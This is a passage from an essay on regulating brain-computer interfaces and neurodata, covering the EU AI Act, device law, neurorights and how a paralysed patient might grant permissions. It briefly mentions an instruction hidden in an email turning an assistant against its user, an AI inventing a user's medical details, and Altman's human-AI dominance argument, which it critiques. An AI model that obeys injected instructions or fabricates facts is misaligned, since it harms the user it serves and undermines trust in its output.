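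Laws in other countries give people similar rights without mentioning the brain. The GDPR entitles people to a copy of their personal data and often to have it erased, with exceptions for research that erasure would seriously damage. In the United States, the FTC went further than the Chilean court on trained models in 2021, when it made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial-recognition models built from users' photos without proper consent. The FTC could in principle demand the same of a company that misused brain recordings.

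### Uses that the law forbids

Consent offers little protection to a worker who is afraid to refuse a monitoring headband, so some rules ban certain uses even if she agrees to them. The EU's AI Act has banned emotion recognition at work and in schools since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to companies that sell such systems and to the employers and schools that use them, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. No authority seems to have announced a fine yet.

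The EU AI Act doesn't treat fatigue as an emotion, so a mine can still monitor its truck drivers for fatigue. An office that used EEG earphones to detect frustration would break the law even if every employee had consented. Attention is a borderline case, but the European Commission's guidelines suggest that the Act's ban on emotion recognition covers it in schools, so a European version of the Chinese classroom headbands would probably be illegal.

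A second ban covers AI that manipulates people or exploits a vulnerability such as a disability. It could protect Ruth, but only if the system distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. If her assistant waited until she was tired to ask for another permission, she would have to show that giving it harmed her significantly. A copilot that nudged her cursor towards a particular shop would probably do too little harm to be banned. Colarocco writes in *Europe’s AI Rulebook Leaves the Mind Exposed* that simpler statistical methods can manipulate people just as well without counting as AI, though ordinary consumer law may still apply.

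The United States has no similar federal ban, but its disability law allows employers to require medical examinations of current employees only if these are job-related and necessary for the business. A compulsory EEG could well count as a medical examination. In a non-binding report in October 2026, the UN Secretary-General called for bans on coercive and abusive uses of neurotechnology and warned that brain recordings could become evidence in court without adequate safeguards, according to Eurasia Review's *Could Your Brain Data Be Used Against You?*.

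### Whether Article 14 protects the wearer

Article 14 of the AI Act comes closer than any other binding law to giving Ruth the powers she needs. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them while they run. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure.

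But the Act gives these abilities to whoever oversees the system, and the organisation using the system chooses that person. Suppose a European clinic provides Ruth's speech decoder and assigns a technician to watch it. The clinic can satisfy Article 14 with a well-trained technician who can stop the decoder, even if Ruth has no way to stop it herself. If she uses it privately at home, no organisation is involved, so the rules on choosing an overseer don't apply. The manufacturer must still build in suitable controls, and may well intend them for her.

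Article 14 of the EU AI Act protects the wearer's health, safety and rights, but doesn't guarantee her any control. At work, for example, the employer chooses the overseer even though the employee wears the sensor. European technical standards could fix this for implants by requiring a stop control that the wearer can operate without relying on the decoder.

The article also doesn't cover much of what earlier sections describe. An implant whose decoder uses a neural network would count as high-risk, because medical devices of that kind need outside approval. An assistant that handles messages and shopping probably wouldn't, even though it can spend Ruth's money. Martin's stimulator may not count as AI, because the Act excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

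The Act's high-risk duties are not in force yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as emotion recognition outside work and school, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed handling AI in medical devices mainly through device law, so Article 14 may never apply directly to implants if legislators agree.

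### Device safety and the wellness exception

Medical-device law protects Martin better than any AI law does. In the United States and Europe, the manufacturer of an implanted stimulator has to show evidence of safety before selling it and report serious problems afterwards. Regulators regularly enforce these requirements, as the recalls of insulin-pump apps and glucose sensors showed.

Since 2023 American law has also required cybersecurity for new medical devices that can connect to the internet. A manufacturer must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses, provide updates, and list the software components in the device. The FDA can refuse an application that leaves this out. The requirement applies when a company asks to sell a device, so it doesn't formally cover an implant in a trial, such as Ruth's. The FDA reviews the risks of the trial separately.

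The FDA generally doesn't review low-risk products sold for "general wellness", meaning the company claims only that they help with things like sleep, relaxation or stress. The claim matters as much as the technology, so a headband sold to help people relax can avoid review, but not if it's sold to treat anxiety disorder. In July 2025 the agency warned the wearables company Whoop that its blood-pressure feature was a medical device. New guidance in January 2026 then allowed more products to estimate measurements like blood pressure, as long as their makers don't claim that they diagnose or treat anything.

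This is reasonable for physical safety, since a headband that only records is unlikely to injure anyone. But it means the FDA doesn't check whether a stress score is accurate, even though an employer or insurer might act on it.

Europe divides products in much the same way. Mahieu (2025) explains in *Why EU Policy Must Catch Up to the Neurotechnology Boom* that medical devices need an independent assessment, whereas consumer devices only have to meet ordinary product-safety and digital rules. In her organisation's survey of nearly 300 companies, consumer firms made up 60% of those working only on neurotechnology. One important exception is equipment that stimulates the brain through the skull with electricity or magnetic fields, which falls under the EU's strictest device rules even if the company makes no medical claim. The exception doesn't cover a headband that plays sounds.

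The EU's Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, which have their own security requirements. Colarocco objects that the Act treats a brain implant like a connected thermostat, but that comparison fits consumer headbands better.

### Continued support

Legal protection is weakest once a trial ends or a company fails. American rules generally don't require a sponsor to maintain a useful implant after a study. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical code for research, requires sponsors to arrange, before a trial begins, care for participants who will still need a treatment after it ends, but the declaration isn't itself law.

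Since January 2025, EU law has required manufacturers to give at least six months' notice if they expect to stop supplying a device and this could seriously harm patients. That notice would have given Second Sight's users time to look for spare parts and ask about MRI scans, though it wouldn't have kept their implants working.

Chile goes further here as well, with a rule that gets much less attention than its constitution. Since 2015, its health code has entitled participants in drug and medical device trials to continue a treatment free of charge for as long as it helps them, although this is of little use if the sponsor goes bankrupt.

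### International standards and guidance

UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology by acclamation in November 2025. In *Safeguarding human agency in the age of neurotechnology*, Curtis writes that it affirms mental privacy, cognitive liberty and meaningful human oversight, and extends beyond medicine. Curtis directs a UNESCO office, so he has reason to stress the Recommendation's importance. It also advises against non-medical use of neurotechnology by children. It doesn't bind governments, and individuals can't sue anyone for ignoring it, but legislators can copy its definitions and ethics boards can already refer to it.

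In October 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, published a paper on governing neurodata that includes a study of 16 companies in six countries. According to LaCasse, in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*, the companies reported dealing with medical-device regulators, but almost none had dealt with a data-protection authority. The sample is small, but the finding fits the gaps described above. Officials who check whether an electrode is safe may never ask how long the company keeps the recording. Most of the companies wanted clearer rules on how to classify neurodata and how device, AI and privacy laws fit together.

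The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, argues in its statement of 8 September 2026 (Ethics Advice Mechanism, *Governing neuro-AI*) that rules on individual data are too narrow when companies reuse recordings across devices, models and cloud services. ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) lists the group's recommendations, which include protecting inferences as well as neurodata and checking whether existing EU laws work together. This approach suits brain foundation models, where one recording can serve many purposes. However, a person who wants her data deleted still needs to know which company in the chain must respond to her request.

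LaCasse reports that Britain's data regulator plans to consult the public on neurodata guidance in early 2027. Such guidance explains how existing law applies without creating new duties, but it would tell companies what the regulator expects before it takes action.

### New rights or better use of old ones

*On pharmacological neuroenhancement as part of the new neurorights' pioneering legislation* describes two 2017 proposals for special rights for the brain. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed rights to cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. Yuste and his colleagues proposed protections for privacy and consent, for agency and identity, and against bias, and fair access to mental enhancement.

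Supporters of a right to mental integrity argue that existing law protects the mind only indirectly. Data protection law covers records, product safety law covers injuries and consumer law covers unfair sales, but a device could change how someone thinks without clearly breaking any of them. Patient X, whose implant began stimulating her reward circuits, might have no physical injury or leaked data to complain about. Such a right would describe what happened to her more accurately, and a court could apply it to technology that legislators hadn't foreseen.

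Opponents reply that such a right often exists already. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects mental as well as physical integrity, and human rights treaties protect privacy and freedom of thought. Canada's privacy commissioner treats neural data as biometric information under existing privacy law, according to Deeth Williams Wall's *Beyond Classification*. Adding a separate right for every technology could also suggest that existing rights do not cover the brain. *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act* describes the debate as coming to an end and notes that the Neurorights Foundation has removed its call for new human rights from its website. Spichak (2025), in *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights*, quotes Yuste calling some of the criticism "poorly informed".

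Girardi's victory supports both sides. The amendment gave him a constitutional claim and led the judges to take brain data seriously. But much of their reasoning relied on a missing customs certificate and an older law about research consent, so he might have won without the amendment. Zhukoff interprets the amendment as a claim by the state to protect its people's minds from foreign technology, and warns that governments could use the same idea to justify controlling what their own citizens think.

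Opponents of a new constitutional right have the better case where strong privacy and device laws already exist, because the right would still need ordinary legislation to specify who must delete which data and by when. Chile has had such a right for five years and still lacks that legislation. Where there are no strong privacy and device laws, a constitutional right at least gives people grounds to sue.

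Either way, legislators have to decide whether to regulate the collection of brain data or its use. José Muñoz, who contributed to a brief supporting Girardi, argues in The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026) for rules based on use, which he thinks would protect people without holding back basic research. Such rules would handle the heart-rate example well, since an employer who acts on a mood score can do the same harm whichever sensor produced it. They would work less well for Ruth's implant. A company could lawfully keep her recordings for years without using them in a forbidden way, then go bankrupt and sell them to a buyer in another country. Because the recordings reveal so much, she also needs a limit on their storage.

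## How much access should a person grant?

The law leaves most of these permissions to Ruth, who can usually agree to almost anything as long as someone has explained it to her. People disagree about how she should decide. Some think she should grant as little access as possible, and others think she should grant whatever she likes. Some would accept wide access if the company owes her loyalty, and some would forbid certain kinds of access even if she wants them.

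### Four positions

The most cautious answer is to grant only the access a task needs. The best argument for this is that Ruth can grant more access later but can't always take back what she has granted, because recordings remain after the decoder they were made for is gone. In *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy*, Ienca (2026) points out that signals from the motor cortex could also reveal how a brain disease is progressing or whether a medicine is working, even if no one decodes a sentence from them.

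Deciding how much access a task needs is difficult. A rule that let decoders use only the brain's commands to the mouth would suit Ruth. Sankaran and Chiong (2026) object in *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns* that it would fail people whose speech-motor cortex is damaged, as it is after some strokes and in some forms of ALS. These patients would probably need a decoder that works on earlier stages of speech, perhaps even the stage at which the brain represents a meaning but hasn't yet put it into words. Those signals are also active when someone watches a film or thinks privately, so even the least access that works for them would be extensive.

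Another view is that a competent adult may grant whatever access she likes. Ruth knows better than any ethics committee how tired she is by evening and how much she values a conversation with her sister. In *Promises but Also Perils*, Lavazza (2026) is mainly worried about surveillance, but he accepts that someone who can't speak might reasonably choose to have her inner speech decoded because it is faster and less tiring. He writes that a uniform ban would need justifying.

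He adds that consenting to one use doesn't mean consenting to all. Ruth could agree to inner-speech decoding while the device is on and still object to continuous recording, long-term storage or training. Users may also overlook reasons to withdraw. *Consent in flux* describes a study in which Kögel and colleagues interviewed nine BCI users, who tended to blame themselves when the device made a mistake. One got cross at not having concentrated properly. Such self-blame is partly a sign that the device has come to feel natural, but a person who mistakes the decoder's errors for her own has less reason to complain about it.

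Nita Farahany defends wide access under a duty of loyalty, which she wants the law to enforce. Writing for CAFE, she describes how Bradford Smith, Neuralink's first participant with ALS, uses Grok to draft his replies. He says he is responsible for the content. He would like a model trained on his past writing that answers with his opinions and in his style. That model would need far more access than one that only spells out his words. People already tell their doctors and lawyers far more than they would if they were strictly cautious, and they are usually better off for it.

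But a lawyer who betrays a client can lose her licence, and Ruth has no comparable protection against a company whose servers she can't inspect. Loyalty doesn't guarantee competence either. Farahany herself imagines an AI that invents details of a user's medical treatment, which it could do while trying to help. It is also unclear what loyalty requires when speed and control conflict. According to Scientific American's *Do Brain-Decoding Devices Threaten People's Privacy?*, unpublished work by researchers at Synchron shows that they can detect when a user is about to pick the wrong option, slightly before she realises it. Correcting the choice automatically would save her time, but the system would act before she could disagree. Matt Angle, the chief executive of Paradromics, calls this an "interesting dial" between agency and speed, and two equally loyal companies could set it differently.

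The remaining position is that some kinds of access should be prohibited even with consent. Most countries already ban the sale of kidneys, partly because the people who agree to sell tend to have few alternatives. An employer's access to inner speech is a good candidate for a similar ban. Lavazza argues that people need privacy to consider ideas they will later reject, and that knowing someone is watching could change how they think. Once a few workers accept such monitoring, the others will find it harder to refuse.

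But a ban can easily harm people it wasn't meant to affect. If legislators prohibited all decoding of inner speech to keep employers from using it, they would also take it away from patients who have no other way to talk. Sankaran and Chiong oppose a blanket ban on decoding meanings for much the same reason. It is better to ban particular uses and terms, such as employers demanding access to inner speech or permissions that users can never withdraw.

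These positions could be combined. Ruth can start by granting the least access, because that is the easiest choice to change later, and grant more when she has a good reason. A duty of loyalty could cover whatever access she grants, and a few bans could protect people in situations where they can't safely say no.

### The argument for merging with AI

Some people in the AI industry think the greater danger is too little access. Altman, in *The Merge*, a blog post from 2017, called a merger of humans and machines "probably our best-case scenario". Sam Altman runs OpenAI, and his argument goes roughly like this:

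1. Superhuman AI is coming, and probably nobody can stop it.
2. Humans and AI will both want to be the dominant species, and only one of them can be.
3. Two species in that position will come into conflict, and humans may fade away.
4. If they merge, they can become one team whose members care about each other.

His idea of a merge could involve electrodes in the brain or just a very close friendship with a chatbot. According to Verdict, Elon Musk said at a Neuralink presentation that even benign AI would leave humans behind, but that a fast enough brain link would let them "go along for the ride". An essay on Hyperdimensional similarly expresses doubt that humans can keep their collective grasp on the world without some fusion with machines.

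Altman wrote in 2025 that "the merge happens slowly", according to TechRadar, and he now has a stake in that merge. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) announced the company's investment in a brain-interface start-up that Altman co-founded in a personal capacity. His stake is a reason to examine his premises carefully, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

The second premise is weak because it treats AI as a single species with an urge to dominate. What an AI system pursues depends on how people built and trained it, and systems from rival companies may compete with one another as much as with humans. The fourth premise is even weaker, because connecting two things doesn't give them the same aims. Ruth's assistant is already closely connected to her, yet an instruction hidden in an email can turn it against her. A brain link would give a hostile AI a new way to influence her,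 and she wouldn't need one to be safe from a friendly AI, although she might still want one to avoid being left behind.

A closer link also may not give the human more control. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 decisions in the time it takes a person to check one. If an implant made her ten times faster, she could check ten of them, but the other 990 would still go ahead unchecked. Altman's experience also suggests this. He wrote that he found it very hard to resist what the algorithms steered him toward, and that he had become extremely addicted to the internet until he made a real effort to stop. He offers this as a sign that the merge has begun, and if it has, its first effect on him was to reduce his control.

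The argument is more persuasive as a proposal for oversight, because people who could absorb information faster might be better at supervising powerful AI. But an implant would have to work better than a well-designed screen, and nobody has shown that one does for a healthy person.

In *The Future of the Mind*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2019) asks when someone who gradually merges with AI would stop being the same person. The person might add a chip to improve her memory, then another to connect her to the internet, and keep going. If a mind depends on a working brain, replacing enough of the brain kills the person, which Schneider calls "brain drain". The Next Web (2019) quotes Schneider's warning of "suicide for the human mind". Nobody knows whether microchips can support consciousness. If they can't, each replacement might reduce the person's consciousness.

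David Chalmers has argued against this last worry. If engineers replaced a person's neurons one at a time with parts that did exactly the same job, she would keep talking and behaving as before, and it would be strange if her consciousness faded without her being able to notice. Schneider's point is that people may have to decide before anyone knows the answer, so she doesn't need to prove him wrong.

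In *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, an interview with John Horgan, she said she would gladly accept slow, biological enhancements, and might gamble on brain chips if a tumour were going to kill her within a month. Her argument hardly affects Ruth's implant, which records activity without replacing anything. It would matter much more for a device that took over someone's memory or judgement. She also has a political objection, which applies even before devices can do that. She doesn't think AI companies, whose ethics boards she compares to a fox guarding a henhouse, should settle the future of the mind.

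### What users say they would trade

People who might need an implant mostly talk about conversation and independence. Branco, Pels and colleagues (2021), in *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Communication*, visited 28 Dutch people with locked-in syndrome, who are aware but almost completely paralysed. The participants ranked direct conversation first among six uses for a brain-computer interface. They also preferred to control it by attempting an action, such as moving or speaking, rather than by reacting to flashing letters or sounds. The interviewers had asked them to imagine a perfect device, so the rankings show what they want more than what they would give up to get it. Only ten said where they would want the electrodes, and eight of them preferred a device outside the body.

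People with spinal cord injuries seem more willing to accept surgery. *High performance communication by people with paralysis using an intracortical brain-computer interface* cites a survey in which those injured high in the neck favoured a hypothetical wireless implant over an EEG cap with wires, by 52% to 39%. Some may just have disliked the wires. *Defining Surgical Terminology and Risk for Brain Computer Interface Technologies* describes a large survey with a similar result, in which patients would accept more risk for an unobtrusive device that they could use by themselves. Willingness also depends on what the device restores. In *Perception of brain-computer interface implantation surgery for motor, sensory, and autonomic restoration*, 70% of participants were at least moderately likely to have surgery to regain a simple grasp, and 98% to regain control of their bladder and bowels.

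That last figure is partly about privacy. In *Qualitative assessment of patients’ attitudes and expectations toward BCIs*, six patients who favoured the technology hoped it would give them more privacy, because they would need less help with washing and other intimate tasks. They might reasonably accept some intrusion from a device that records the brain in exchange for needing less of this help.

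In 2011, Jane Huggins and colleagues asked 61 people with ALS how well a brain-computer interface would have to work. To satisfy 84% of them, it would need to get 90% of commands right and leave standby by accident no more than once every two to four hours. That allows four to eight accidents in a 16-hour day, which might be tolerable in a device that types letters but would be far too many in one that speaks its user's thoughts aloud.

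None of these results shows how much extra speed people would want before accepting a given risk of exposing a thought. Sankaran and Chiong think researchers should work out such trade-offs with prospective users. For example, researchers could let people try two prototypes for a month, one that produces 30 words a minute and another that produces 60 but outputs an unintended sentence about once a week.

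### Why a headset buyer should answer differently

Sankaran and Chiong report that existing communication aids produce fewer than 15 words a minute, compared with 78 for a speech implant in one trial. A 300-word letter takes 20 minutes at 15 words a minute and about four at 78. At the faster rate, Ruth can take part in a conversation instead of answering after everyone has moved on. A healthy person who buys a headband can already talk and type, and gets a relaxation score of doubtful accuracy.

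How each person would manage without the device matters more than whether it is called medical or an enhancement. Erler and Müller point out that an implant for a paralysed person can be both, because it restores the use of a computer through an ability that healthy people don't have. If a headband could reliably warn its owner of epileptic seizures, she would have good reason to grant it more access, however it was labelled.

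Ruth's need gives her a stronger reason to grant access, but it also makes it harder for her to reject bad terms. She therefore needs more legal protection than the headband's owner, who can stop wearing it. The law can leave more to the owner's choice, provided no employer or school is pressuring her. But the owner gains so little that she has hardly any reason to let the company store her recordings.

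### Deciding one permission at a time

Ruth doesn't have to choose a general attitude to AI. For each permission that someone asks her to add, she can consider four questions:

1. What does it add to what she can already do?
2. Would a narrower permission do nearly as well?
3. If something goes wrong, can anyone undo the effects?
4. Can she refuse later without penalty, and check that the refusal worked?

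She shouldn't simply count the favourable answers. A large benefit can justify a permission that is hard to reverse, but a small convenience can't.

A person should decide separately which inferences to allow. Ienca suggests that decoding what someone is thinking or trying to say should be based on consent for a particular purpose. For statistical inferences about a person's traits or health, he wants independent oversight and a review of whether the inference is necessary and proportionate. Under this approach, Ruth's permission to decode her words would not allow the manufacturer to estimate each month how fast her ALS is progressing. She might well agree to that estimate if her neurologist asked for it.

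The table applies the questions to three versions of her implant.

| Question | Attempted speech, decoded at home | Inner speech, unlocked by a keyword | Continuous inner speech, sent to a cloud assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it add? | A much faster voice | Less effort, and perhaps more speed | No keyword, and help she hasn't asked for |
| Would less do? | Only if an eye tracker is fast enough for her | Yes, while she can manage attempted speech | Yes, the keyword version could send finished requests |
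| Can anyone undo the effects? | She can erase recordings, but surgery carries lasting risks | Nobody can take back a thought once others have heard it | Probably not, because copies and trained models may remain |
| Is refusal free and checkable? | Largely, if the implant works without a company account | Partly, because she can't see what it processes while locked | No, because she can't inspect the company's servers |
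| Verdict | Grant | Grant only if attempted speech exhausts her and errors are rare | Refuse |

Ruth should reconsider the attempted-speech version if tests showed that her decoder often printed words she had only thought, or if the manufacturer started requiring cloud storage. If she had not yet had surgery and her eye tracker still worked well for her, she might reasonably wait.

The keyword version is a closer call. Kunz and colleagues found that inner speech took less effort and was more comfortable than attempted speech. It also avoids the limits that breathing places on people with paralysis, so it might eventually be faster. But the error rates in their large-vocabulary tests were too high for ordinary conversation. *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* warns that a start signal can interrupt the flow of speech. To limit the harm from a false unlock, Ruth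 could have the text appear on her own screen and confirm it with her eyes before the voice speaks.

Her verdict would become a clear yes if attempted speech left her exhausted after ten minutes, the error rate fell a lot, and the system wrongly unlocked no more than about once a month. It would become a no if the manufacturer kept recordings made while the system was supposed to be locked.

The continuous version adds little. If the keyword takes three seconds and Ruth uses it 60 times a day, doing without it saves her three minutes. But the continuous version also sends 16 hours of inner speech outside her home each day, and a company could store that data to build better decoders. The system could do harm even if it decoded poorly, since, as Lavazza notes, a wrong guess about someone's thoughts can still be intrusive if other people believe it.

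If the assistant ran entirely in her home and discarded everything except her requests, the continuous version would be much closer to the keyword one. Someone who could no longer deliberately signal it to start might have good reason to accept that version. It is hard to see what would justify the cloud connection as well. Even so, it would be difficult to defend a law that stopped every adult from choosing it, though lawmakers could easily justify forbidding employers, insurers and care homes to require it.

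### When the permission exposes someone else

Suppose Ruth, like Bradford Smith, wants a language model that writes as she does. She trains it at home on ten years of messages, and it reproduces her jokes and turns of phrase. The answers to all four questions favor granting this access. It adds a lot, a model trained on less would sound less like her, she can delete the model, and she can stop using it without losing her voice.

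But the messages include everything Ruth's cousin Dina wrote about her divorce, and Dina never agreed to let the model read or use what she wrote. One evening the model drafts a reply to a neighbour that mentions the divorce, and Ruth is tired and approves the draft.

The method missed the problem because all four questions are about Ruth. It needs a fifth question about who else the permission exposes and whether they can object. Getting consent from everyone who ever wrote to her would be impossible, and requiring it would hold her to a stricter standard than people who can speak, who remember what their cousins tell them and sometimes repeat it when they shouldn't. A fairer compromise would be to train the model only on messages Ruth sent, keep it at home, and leave out any conversation the other person asks her to exclude. Some risk would remain because her own replies mention the divorce.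 If the model could run only on a company's servers, she should refuse, or at least ask Dina first.

Deciding whether to share her brain recordings for research is harder still, because she can't ask the people it might affect. The recordings could help the next person with ALS to speak after less training, but decoders that need less training might also be easier to use on people who don't want to cooperate. Lavazza stresses that turning today's speech implants into surveillance tools would take much more research. He argues that a patient's choice can't authorise later uses on others, but that responsibility for those risks belongs to researchers, funders, regulators and the wider public rather than to patients. Ruth could reasonably share her recordings for research on restoring speech, under terms that exclude other uses. Funders and regulators would then have to decide who else may use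 the resulting methods.
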